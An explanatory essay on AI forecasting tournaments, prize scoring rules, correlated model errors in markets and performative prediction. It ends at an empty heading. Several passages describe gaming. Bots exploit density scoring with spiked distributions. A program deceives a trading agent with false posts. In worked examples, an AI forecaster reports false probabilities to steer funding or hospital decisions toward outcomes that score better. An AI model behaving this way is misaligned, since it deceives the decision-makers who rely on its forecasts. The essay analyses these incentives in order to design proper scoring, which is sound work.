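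In spring, the Pros beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams were equally likely to win each question, a lead that big would occur less than 1% of the time. The Pros would therefore have clearly won on a count of wins, but the teams nearly tied on average margin. This can happen when one team makes more extreme forecasts, because it often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. In Q4 2024, the Pros made more extreme forecasts than the top bot. The highest fifth of their forecasts averaged 87%, compared with 76% for the bot's.

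A score on a single question is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. One of that bot's best scores was on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The bot gave this a 3% chance, apparently because it used a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave it 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, and the bot gained 124 points because of its error.

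The Pros look stronger against the bots as individuals than as a team. On a leaderboard that ranked bots and Pros individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. But each Pro could read the other nine Pros' forecasts before finalizing their own, and the bots could not, so the team comparison is fairer.

Combining more bots helps only up to a point. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear best size. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then leveled off at about 50 bots. Taking the median removes the occasional wild forecast, but the result will still be mediocre if most of the bots are.

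### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held three times a year. Metaculus lets bots enter but doesn't give them prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, and concludes that humans and AI are in a "statistical dead heat." The top three places are weak evidence for that, because with about fifty questions and more than a thousand entrants, whoever finishes at the top has probably been lucky as well as good.

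The summer Cup gives somewhat better evidence, because several different systems did well. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville. The leader, a bot called laertes, had 661 points to the best human's 621, though the Cup was still running. The Cup rewards prompt updating on news as well as judgment, because it averages scores over time, and bots can update at any hour.

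Ordinary bots do less well than their overall ranks suggest. In the spring Cup, a simple Metaculus bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in this smaller group, and it finished in the group's bottom half.

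### Why a score can fall when the forecasts don't get worse

Peer scores on each question sum to zero, so they can't show whether the whole field has improved. For example, if a bot's log score averages −0.50 and its rivals average −0.60, its Peer score is +10. If the rivals improve to −0.45 the next season and the bot still averages −0.50, its Peer score drops to −5.

The template bots that Metaculus runs as a baseline have fallen in the rankings. Each bot gives a different language model news articles and the same short prompt, then combines five answers. The prompt has changed little since 2024. A template bot won in Q1 2025, and another, using OpenAI's o3, came second of 96 in Q2. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. The best of them, which used the newer GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173, and the o3 bot finished outside the top 20.

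o3 had probably not become much worse at forecasting, but its rivals had newer models and better software around them. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey were all using GPT-5.2 or later.

An absolute score depends on the questions, though not on rivals' forecasts. The bot team's average Baseline score fell from 62 in Q3 2024 to 29 in Q4, although its result against the Pros improved slightly. Metaculus attributes the fall to its decision to ask more uncertain questions. A perfect forecaster would average a Baseline score of zero on events with a 50% chance and 100 on events that are certain.

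The Pros are a better reference point, because they answer the same questions as the bots and their forecasts don't depend on how many good bots enter. This works only while the Pros' skill stays about the same. If they began relying on AI tools, for instance, a bot team could improve a great deal without gaining on them. An unchanged bot can also serve as a reference point. If Metaculus kept the o3 bot running with the same prompt and sources, a new bot's head-to-head score against it would show progress that the Peer score doesn't capture.

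### How the prize money is divided

To divide the prize pool, Metaculus adds up each entrant's Peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. Entrants with negative totals get nothing. The others share the pool in proportion to the squares of their totals, so an entrant with total T receives

T² / (T² + R),

where R is the sum of the other winners' squared totals. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives an example with a $1,000 pool and three positive totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, which earn $762, $190 and $48. The second forecaster is as good as the first but joined halfway through, and half the total earns a quarter of the money. (Metaculus has since stopped paying prizes below $50, so the third would now get nothing.)

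Making prizes proportional to the square of each forecaster's total score is a compromise between two other rules. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying in proportion to the totals themselves would have spread the money too thinly. The previous rule, based on an exponential, gave the winner an average of 41% of the pool, while squaring would have given the winners of the same tournaments 21%. The totals use Peer scores because easy questions don't inflate them. Adding five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise would lift a typical Baseline total from 1,200 to 1,700 and double its square, but it would leave the Peer total unchanged.

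Squaring totals rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 1,000 has a square of 1 million, while an even chance of 500 or 1,500 has an average square of 1.25 million. An entrant can make its total more variable by moving its forecasts away from its rivals', so the rule encourages entrants to exaggerate their disagreement with rivals. The table shows the best report on one question for an entrant that believes the probability is 70% when all its rivals say 50%. It assumes that the entrant expects only a small share of the pool, its total stays positive and the questions are independent.

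| Expected total from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |

The distortion shrinks as an entrant's total score grows, because the loss from a worse expected score is multiplied by the total, while the gain from extra variability is not. This supports Metaculus's description of the rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The winner in spring 2026 had a total of 5,442, so it had almost no reason to exaggerate. Weaker entrants had more reason to, especially those near zero or the $50 minimum, because they had little to lose.

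The incentive reverses for an entrant expecting more than a quarter of the pool. Each additional point then adds less to its share than the last, so it benefits from staying closer to its rivals. The top ten totals from spring 2026 imply that even the winner's share was below 15%, so this wouldn't have applied to anyone.

Related questions make gambling more attractive, because one guess can affect many scores. Metaculus therefore gives them less weight. In its original scheme, each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three related questions together count as 1.5 questions.

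Ranking by totals also rewards answering more questions, because skipped questions add nothing to the total. In spring, two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. Metaculus accepts this because a high average over a few questions may be luck. But the ranking also reflects how reliably a bot runs, so a bot can lose places because its model provider had an outage.

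### Have bot makers gamed the scores?

There is little evidence that bots have distorted their forecasts to win tournaments. Metaculus surveys bot developers after each season, and its *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares the spring 2026 answers with the average spot Peer scores of about 40 bots.

| Practice | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extremizing forecasts with code | −0.30 | 0.055 |
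| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | −0.03 | 0.853 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |

None of the 33 features tested was significant after correction for the number of tests. If anything, bots that extremized did worse. The survey results also don't show why developers made these choices. A developer might extremize because a model is too cautious, which would bring its forecasts closer to what the evidence supports. Checking a market was positively correlated with performance, so some bots may owe part of their success to other people's forecasts, though checking a market is not necessarily herding. Three of the 13 successful developers surveyed after Q4 2024 also said their bots looked for related forecasts.

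The winner of that season, Phil Godzin, seems to have aimed for accuracy. He explained proper scoring to his models, warned them that they had been overconfident in the past, and averaged their forecasts after dropping the two most extreme.

The clearest case of gaming exploited the format of numeric questions. Metaculus scores these by the probability density at the true value, which is higher when a forecaster concentrates more probability close to that value. Some quantities, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, can only be whole numbers. A few developers had their bots put all the probability in narrow spikes at whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution." Putting the same probability into a spike half as wide doubles the density and adds 0.69 nats to the log score, even though the bot is no better at predicting deliveries. People have to draw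 their forecasts on a screen and can't easily do this. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it now converts the question to a format with separate whole-number outcomes.

### Older complaints about forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen identified several of these incentive problems in 2021, when nearly all the entrants were human. They warned that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters reasons to withhold useful information and to distort their probabilities to win one of the few prizes. They also proved that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, was improper.

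Metaculus has largely dealt with the complaint about prizes. Under the old rule, a single forecaster sometimes took more than 90% of the pool. Now everyone with a large enough positive total score gets a share, so moving up one place adds only the prize money that the extra points earn. First place still brings publicity, which may matter more than the money to a company selling forecasts.

Metaculus has only partly resolved the complaint about copying the community forecast. It has replaced its old points system and hides the community forecast at first, but copying the forecast once it is visible still works very well. The community forecast averages a Peer score of 14.8 and would have ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

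Withholding information is harder to prevent. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one said they had cut back after realizing that sharing was against their interest. Metaculus later introduced medals for insightful comments, and bot makers must now complete the survey about their methods to receive a prize. These measures reward sharing separately, but helping a rival during a tournament still hurts the forecaster who does it.

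Sempere and Lawsen also described how any score based on the average of the field can be manipulated. Someone could create extra accounts and submit bad forecasts from them to raise the score of their main account. This raises honest rivals' scores too, but under the squared prize rule it still changes how the money is divided. In Sylvain's example, suppose the fake accounts add 10 points per question to everyone else's score. The third forecaster's total rises from 300 to 600, and their share of the pool rises from 4.8% to 11.3%. Organizers can only prevent this by policing accounts.

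## What goes wrong when many similar AI forecasters share a market?

When forecasters are similar, each extra one adds little information, and nobody corrects the mistakes they all make. Developers who build on the same few language models and search the same news can duplicate each other's forecasts by accident, as someone who enters a tournament from several fake accounts does on purpose.

Averaging forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors with variance V, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

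(V/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of V/m, so the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from ten forecasters to 100 adds almost no accuracy. Shared errors may partly explain why teams of Metaculus bots stopped improving once they had about ten members.

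### How alike are models' forecasts?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. By the formula, the three models together would be worth 1.2 independent forecasters.

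That correlation is inflated because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters' estimates scatter independently by about 20 points around a true probability of 50%. They share no mistakes, but their errors measured this way have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't.

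The Metaculus crowd's Brier score allows a rough correction for luck. It was 0.084 on these questions, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If luck alone would produce an error of roughly 0.084, the models' errors of judgment still have a correlation of about 0.5, and the three models, though from different companies, are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions, again without search. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on events before the training cutoffs and 0.62 on later ones. The increase came mostly from four Claude models, which gave similar cautious forecasts when they couldn't know the answer. This measure has the same weakness as Spiro's, because two models that answer 30% to everything have identical errors even if they share no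 beliefs about the events.

Quiz questions avoid the problem because their answers don't depend on luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Forecasting requires judging evidence as well as recalling facts, so these results don't measure how correlated forecasting errors are. But they suggest that switching to a rival company's model adds less independence than one might hope.

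Mantic's researchers measured the effect on forecasts directly. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. They use the earlier formula for mixing a forecast with the market price, extended to several equally weighted forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

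Averaging two models' forecasts of 60% and 80% gives a squared error 0.01 lower than the average of their individual squared errors, but averaging gains nothing if both models forecast 70%.

The best team of five forecasts used two from Mantic's own trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 Baseline points and removing the trained model lowered it by about 0.6, but removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. These differences are small and based on 113 questions, which the researchers also used to choose the teams, so another tournament might produce a different ranking. All the models also read research that Mantic's agents had collected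 in advance, which probably made their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own research.

Training can make models more similar or less similar. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* compared versions of the Tulu 3 model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kind of answer that judges prefer. On two-option quiz questions, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. The large version also became more accurate, from 68% to 78%, so preference training can improve a single forecaster while reducing the benefit of adding more copies. By contrast, Mantic's training on real outcomes produced a model that agreed less with the others.

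In the same study, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on these questions through Hanson's market maker. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may make shared mistakes unusually likely.

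Mixing in another model family lowered the correlation to 0.40. Giving each copy a different role, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Giving agents different evidence may also help. Xu et al. describe work in which agents that each received their own part of the evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than agents that all read the same material.

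In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) let models review one another's forecasts on 202 Metaculus questions. The reviews improved accuracy in groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not in groups of identical models. A developer can also leave out models that reason like others already in the group. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) describes sorting 25 models into groups by how they reason and taking one model from each of three groups. These three models beat a vote of all 25 on both benchmarks, with 88% fewer model calls.

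### How a price becomes an echo

Copying makes a crowd of forecasters look larger than it is and slows its response to news. Suppose five forecasters have researched an event and all say 50%, and 95 others copy them. One of the five then finds strong evidence and moves to 90%. The average of the five researchers rises by 8 points, but the average of all 100 forecasts rises by only 0.4, and their median stays at 50%. If the copiers keep updating to the latest average, the crowd's average takes 14 rounds to move halfway to the researchers' new average.

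A trader who accepts the market price has no reason to trade, so copying the price doesn't move it. The harm comes when a forecaster mistakes the price for new evidence. Suppose a mistaken order lifts a price from 50 to 60 cents, and a news article reports the new odds. An AI forecaster that finds both the price and the article may treat them as two separate signals, raise its estimate to 65% and buy. The next forecaster then sees a price of 65 cents, though no new evidence supports the rise from 50.

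Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward those the models later produced, but no more than expected from people learning more about the events. This is very weak evidence against copying, because the crowd's post-launch forecasts date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and Spiro estimated that the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

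Training on prices can create a slower loop. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trading agent learns from prices that other agents' trades produced. Suppose prices on one type of question are 10 points too low, and models trained on those prices come to have 80% of the influence on new prices. Even if every other trader prices the questions correctly, the new prices will still be 8 points too low, and models trained on those will leave the next ones 6.4 points too low. Training on outcomes breaks the loop, as long as the traders don't influence the events.

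Copying also reduces the reward for research. Chen and colleagues cite a 1980 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that prices can reveal only part of the available information. If a price already reflected everything, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the price could not reflect what research finds. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough that traders can recover the cost of their research by correcting them.

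Copies of an agent reduce the reward each can expect. In the earlier example of Hanson's market, a trader who correctly moved the price from 50 to 70 cents expected to make $8.23. Suppose finding the evidence costs $2. One agent earns a good return, but if ten copies do the same research, whichever trades first takes the whole profit. Each copy can expect only 82 cents, so it loses money on average. With four copies, each roughly breaks even, and together they spend $8 on evidence that one could have found for $2.

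If fast followers notice the researcher's first ten purchases and push the price to 70 cents, the researcher expects to make only $1.88 from trading, which is less than the $2 cost of looking for the evidence. A researcher who expects this won't look, and the price stays at 50 cents.

### What each score pays a copy

Suppose nine copies of one model report 60%, the best forecast possible from public evidence. A tenth forecaster can also report 60%, report 61% for no reason, or do research that will move its honest forecast to either 80% or 40% with equal probability.

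| Tenth forecaster's choice | Expected Brier score | Expected margin over the copies | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 10% |
| Report 61% without new evidence | 0.2401 | −0.0001 | 60% |
| Do the research and report honestly | 0.20 | +0.04 | 70% |

The Brier score and the margin over the other entrants reward the research equally, but a copy earns nothing when the sponsor pays for the margin. If the sponsor instead pays for any improvement on the Brier score of 0.25 that an uninformed forecast gets, it pays all ten forecasters in full for what is really one forecast.

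A prize for first place rewards a forecaster for differing from the others, whether or not it knows anything new. Moving its forecast to 61% raises the tenth forecaster's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, while honest research adds only 10 more. Prizes for rank would therefore make a crowd of similar models look more diverse without adding much information.

A difference score also depends on the reference. If ten copies of the researching agent enter, each scores the full 0.04 against a price recorded beforehand but zero against the other copies.

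### Language models in simulated markets

A market for an event eventually settles against the outcome, but traders in other assets may care mainly about what the next trader will pay. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a laboratory market of that kind, first designed for people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. Each period, the price is

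(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The asset's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. Agents earn up to 1,300 points for an accurate forecast and nothing if they miss by more than 7.

This is an absolute score, but it rewards agreeing with the other agents because the forecasts determine the price. If all six agents keep forecasting 200, the price settles at about 193 and everyone earns something. An agent that forecasts the fundamental value of 60 while the others forecast 200 earns nothing.

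Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles much as people do. Markets that mixed models were unpredictable. Identical setups could end in stable prices or repeated bubbles, sometimes even when only a minority of the agents were prone to bubbles. Advanced models that recognized the fundamental value on their own began following trends when the other agents did, which could increase their earnings but also make prices more volatile. Mixing models therefore didn't guarantee stable prices, although diversity does improve an average of independent forecasts.

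*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a market closer to a stock exchange. Either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split between two models traded for 20 periods, with each agent starting with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per period and had a constant fundamental value of 14. The agents expected recent price rises to continue and traded on these expectations more consistently than human investors do. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged such habits and larger when prompts encouraged them. A system prompt used by many agents could therefore matter as much as a widely used model.

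Prices were steadier with older models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that in a similar market, the price averaged 14.65 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.43 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even so, language models are not always good at finding the right price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that when agents posted bids and offers in a double auction, prices converged on the competitive level less well than in human markets.

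Copies of one model can make the same trade without herding (following others) or even seeing one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, but that doesn't help much if the agents' own judgments already agree. The survey also describes a simulation in which similar prompts led to correlated trading. It found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

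Predictable traders are also easier to exploit. In another simulation the survey covers, a trading program that controlled posts on a social feed learned to mislead a trader that followed the feed's sentiment. This raised the program's profit by about 50%. If many agents interpret a feed in the same way, one false post could mislead them all.

### Do AI traders correct prices?

Similar traders can still improve a market price if their forecasts are more accurate than the price. Ten copies of a forecaster provide little more information than one, but together they have more money to trade with, and it is more likely that at least one of them is watching when news arrives.

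Automated traders remove some mistakes very quickly. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examines more than 75 million snapshots of the order books for 173 basketball games. Within a single market, a trader can sometimes lock in a profit, for example by buying both "yes" and "no" for less than a dollar in total. Only seven such opportunities appeared during games, across 3,042 markets, and they lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. The prices were therefore consistent with one another, but consistent prices can still be wrong. "Yes" at 60 cents and "no" at 40 cents are consistent even if the true probability is 80%. The automated traders may also have been simple programs rather than language models.

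Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but that these returns became less predictable as more investors adopted language models. One would expect this if AI traders were moving the information into prices faster. Less predictable returns also mean a smaller reward for the next trader who reads the same news.

Wang and colleagues found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as Polymarket prices when they could search, but that every model was less accurate than the market when it couldn't. They suggest that search lets a model gather public information that the price already reflects. If so, such models could help keep a price up to date but would rarely add information that the market lacks.

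Trading results are mixed. In Hanson's market, a trader who loses money on average is making the price less accurate. On an exchange, spreads and fees can also cause losses, so losing money is weaker evidence of this. The six models that Zhang and colleagues tested all lost real money on Kalshi, which suggests they weren't correcting its prices. But Astral Codex Ten describes meetings with developers who say their systems have made large profits on Kalshi, Polymarket and the stock market. Developers who lost money are less likely to talk about it, so we can't infer from these accounts how AI traders do on average.

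### Paying for added information

A wagering scheme asks each forecaster for a probability and a stake, and uses the stakes as weights when it combines the forecasts. In an older design, each forecaster receives

stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score of everyone).

A forecaster who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible, and one who doesn't should stake nothing, so the stakes don't show how large an advantage each forecaster expects. The scheme's guarantee of honesty also assumes that forecasters wouldn't change their minds after seeing the others' reports, which is doubtful for forecasters who learn from one another.

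Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, fix both problems by paying

w × (own score − comparison score − c × w),

where w is the stake, c is a constant and the comparison score depends only on the other forecasters. The forecaster's report affects only its own score, so honesty is optimal whatever the others do. If it expects an advantage of a over the comparison score, its expected payment is wa − cw², which is highest when w = a/(2c). With c = 0.1, an expected advantage of 0.04 leads to a stake of 0.2, and half the advantage leads to half the stake. A model that expects no advantage stakes nothing and has no influence on the combined forecast.

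Luo and colleagues trained language models to choose their stakes this way, and the combined predictions were about as accurate as those from methods that learn the weights centrally. The organizer may have to pay a subsidy, but can cap it at an amount that doesn't grow with the number of forecasters. In one version of the mechanism, a forecaster's expected payment always falls when a rival improves, but, as with the Peer score, someone who blends the others' forecasts can sometimes make a guaranteed profit. The other version rules out guaranteed profits, but a rival's improvement doesn't always lower a forecaster's expected payment.

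Neither version is designed to detect duplicate models. Suppose each model's score is compared with the plain average of the others' scores, which the general design allows. If one of ten models has evidence that gives it an advantage of 0.04 over the rest, it stakes 0.2. If five of the ten are copies with this evidence, each has an expected advantage of only 0.022 and stakes 0.11. Together, the copies stake 0.56, which is 2.8 times as much on the same evidence, so that evidence could outweigh equally good evidence that only one model has.

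Marginal-contribution payments deal with duplicates more directly, by paying each forecaster for how much it improves the combined forecast. The simplest version removes one forecaster at a time and measures how much worse the combined forecast gets. If two copies have found the same evidence, which improves the forecast by 0.04, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero even though their evidence was useful. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each forecaster's contribution over every order in which the forecasters could have joined. Each copy then gets 0.02, and ten copies would get 0.004 each.

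Vitali and Pinson explain that paying forecasters for how much they improve the combined forecast captures the value of their information but is hard to reconcile with honest reporting and a balanced budget. Suppose a market averages two forecasts, and one forecaster reports 50% while the other believes 70%. If the second reports 70%, the average is 60%, which by its own estimate improves the expected Brier score by 0.03 over the first forecast alone. If it reports 90%, the average is 70% and the improvement is 0.04, so it earns more by exaggerating. For this reason, Vitali and Pinson's own market pays for individual accuracy, even though this means paying in full for duplicate forecasts.

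Shapley payments also reward opening fake accounts. If two forecasters hold the same evidence and one of them opens a second account, the three accounts get 0.0133 each, and the cheater's total rises from 0.02 to 0.027. The researchers who tested the Llama markets suggest that platforms consider asking traders which models they use. That would help an organizer spot possible duplicates, though two traders could use the same model with different evidence.

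Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when a market's sponsor ignores duplication. The sponsor paid an agent to monitor evidence about whether datasets would be released on time. Paying for each report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeated reports and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. Paying per report also reduced the benefit of having a better trading agent. When the sponsor paid for new evidence, clients of the stronger Claude Sonnet agents earned 12.5 more per episode, in the simulation's own units, than clients of the weaker Haiku agents. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9, too small to distinguish from zero. The settlement result comes from 40 highly simplified simulations and the profit result from only six, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how large it would be in a real market.

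## Does competition stop forecasters from influencing what they predict?

It does if the forecasters have the same information and can affect events only through their forecasts, because scoring them against one another then removes the reward for steering events. But if a forecaster can also act in the world, competition can increase that reward.

The earlier arguments for honest reporting assumed that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Most work on scoring rules assumes this too, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly. But forecasts often do affect events. For example, a forecast of high inflation can change what people buy, which changes inflation. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026)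 explains that it can make forecasts self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

An absolute score gives the forecaster a stake in how predictable events are. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best when p is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a company can fund one of two projects and asks an AI forecaster how likely each is to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance and project B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company funds A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead gives A a 5% chance and B an honest 10%, the company funds B, and the expected score improves to 0.09, since lower Brier scores are better. The company never tries A, so the false forecast is never scored. The log score, for which higher is better, creates the same incentive, with an expected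 score of −0.325 if the company funds B and −0.693 if it funds A.

### A single forecast that changes the event

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that directly affect the event they predict. The paper's standard of honesty is a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

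In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is r, the chance of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

This gives the following results for a forecaster judged by its Brier score.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
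| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are fixed points, but the forecaster gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. It could have honestly forecast 10%, which would have left the bank fairly safe.

The best report can be dishonest even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose a forecast of 60% would be correct, and raising the forecast by 10 points raises the event's chance by 4 points. The best report under the Brier score is then 80%, even though making it raises the event's chance to only 68%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never the best report.

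For yes-or-no events, a score can be designed to keep the error as small as desired, but it is impractical. If the event's chance moves as much as the forecast does, keeping the error within one percentage point requires a score that weights accuracy about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that deters it in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

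These results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when looking for the highest-scoring report. Training on past questions doesn't directly reward this, because the model's answer can't change an outcome that has already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that learning methods that treat the outcome's probability as constant during each update tend to lead to fixed points.

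A model could still learn in other ways to influence what it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or that competition might favor models that happen to influence events. A model trained only on historical data might also start influencing events once it is deployed and knows that people act on its forecasts.

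### Scoring forecasters against one another

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response to a forecast can remove its direct influence, but this leads back to the problem with the two projects. Hudson cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike makes honesty optimal for a single forecaster.

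The published version of the paper, Hudson (2025), gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to provide the care, which gives the forecaster an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the hospital withholds it and the forecaster's expected score is 0.09.

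Two other remedies need only one forecaster. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that strict incentives for honesty about every action require the decision-maker to give each one some chance of being chosen, even terrible ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask the expert to recommend an action and forecast its results. Hudson objects that rewarding the expert for good results requires the decision-maker to specify how much each outcome is worth.

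Hudson's own proposal uses at least two forecasters. Each receives its proper score for the chosen action minus the others' average score for that action. Kilgour and Gerchak use the same subtraction, but here a forecaster's report can change which project the company funds, and therefore the score being subtracted. This change in the subtracted score cancels the gain from steering the company's choice.

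Suppose the funded project has a true chance p, the rival reports it honestly and the forecaster reports r. The forecaster's expected margin is

[p(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] = −(r − p)².

The project's predictability, p(1 − p), has canceled out. An honest forecaster expects a margin of zero whichever project the company funds.

The company also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favorable forecast for each project.

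| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Project funded | First forecaster's expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| Says 5% for A | Says 5% for A | B | 0 |
| Honest | Says 5% for A | A | +0.20 |
| Says 60% for B | Says 60% for B | B | 0 |
| Honest | Says 60% for B | B | +0.25 |

If both forecasters understate A or both overstate B, either one can gain by reporting honestly, so neither pair of false forecasts is stable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the decision-maker picks the action it would choose with full information and gets honest forecasts for that action. Hudson also proves that a score that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike must have this form to guarantee such a result, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

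With two forecasters, the company can average their forecasts instead, but averaging can fail in larger groups. If 19 of 20 forecasters give A a 0% chance of success, the last one can raise the average to at most 5%, which is too low to get A funded.

The guarantee is weaker for projects the company doesn't fund. Under the Brier score, both forecasters could give B any chance from 0% to just under 50% without giving the other a way to profit. The log score rules out forecasts below about 0.1%, because a rival could profit from one by claiming that B has slightly more than a 50% chance and getting it funded. To get honest forecasts for several projects, the company can choose at random among the projects it finds acceptable, without risking funding a terrible one.

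### The training experiments

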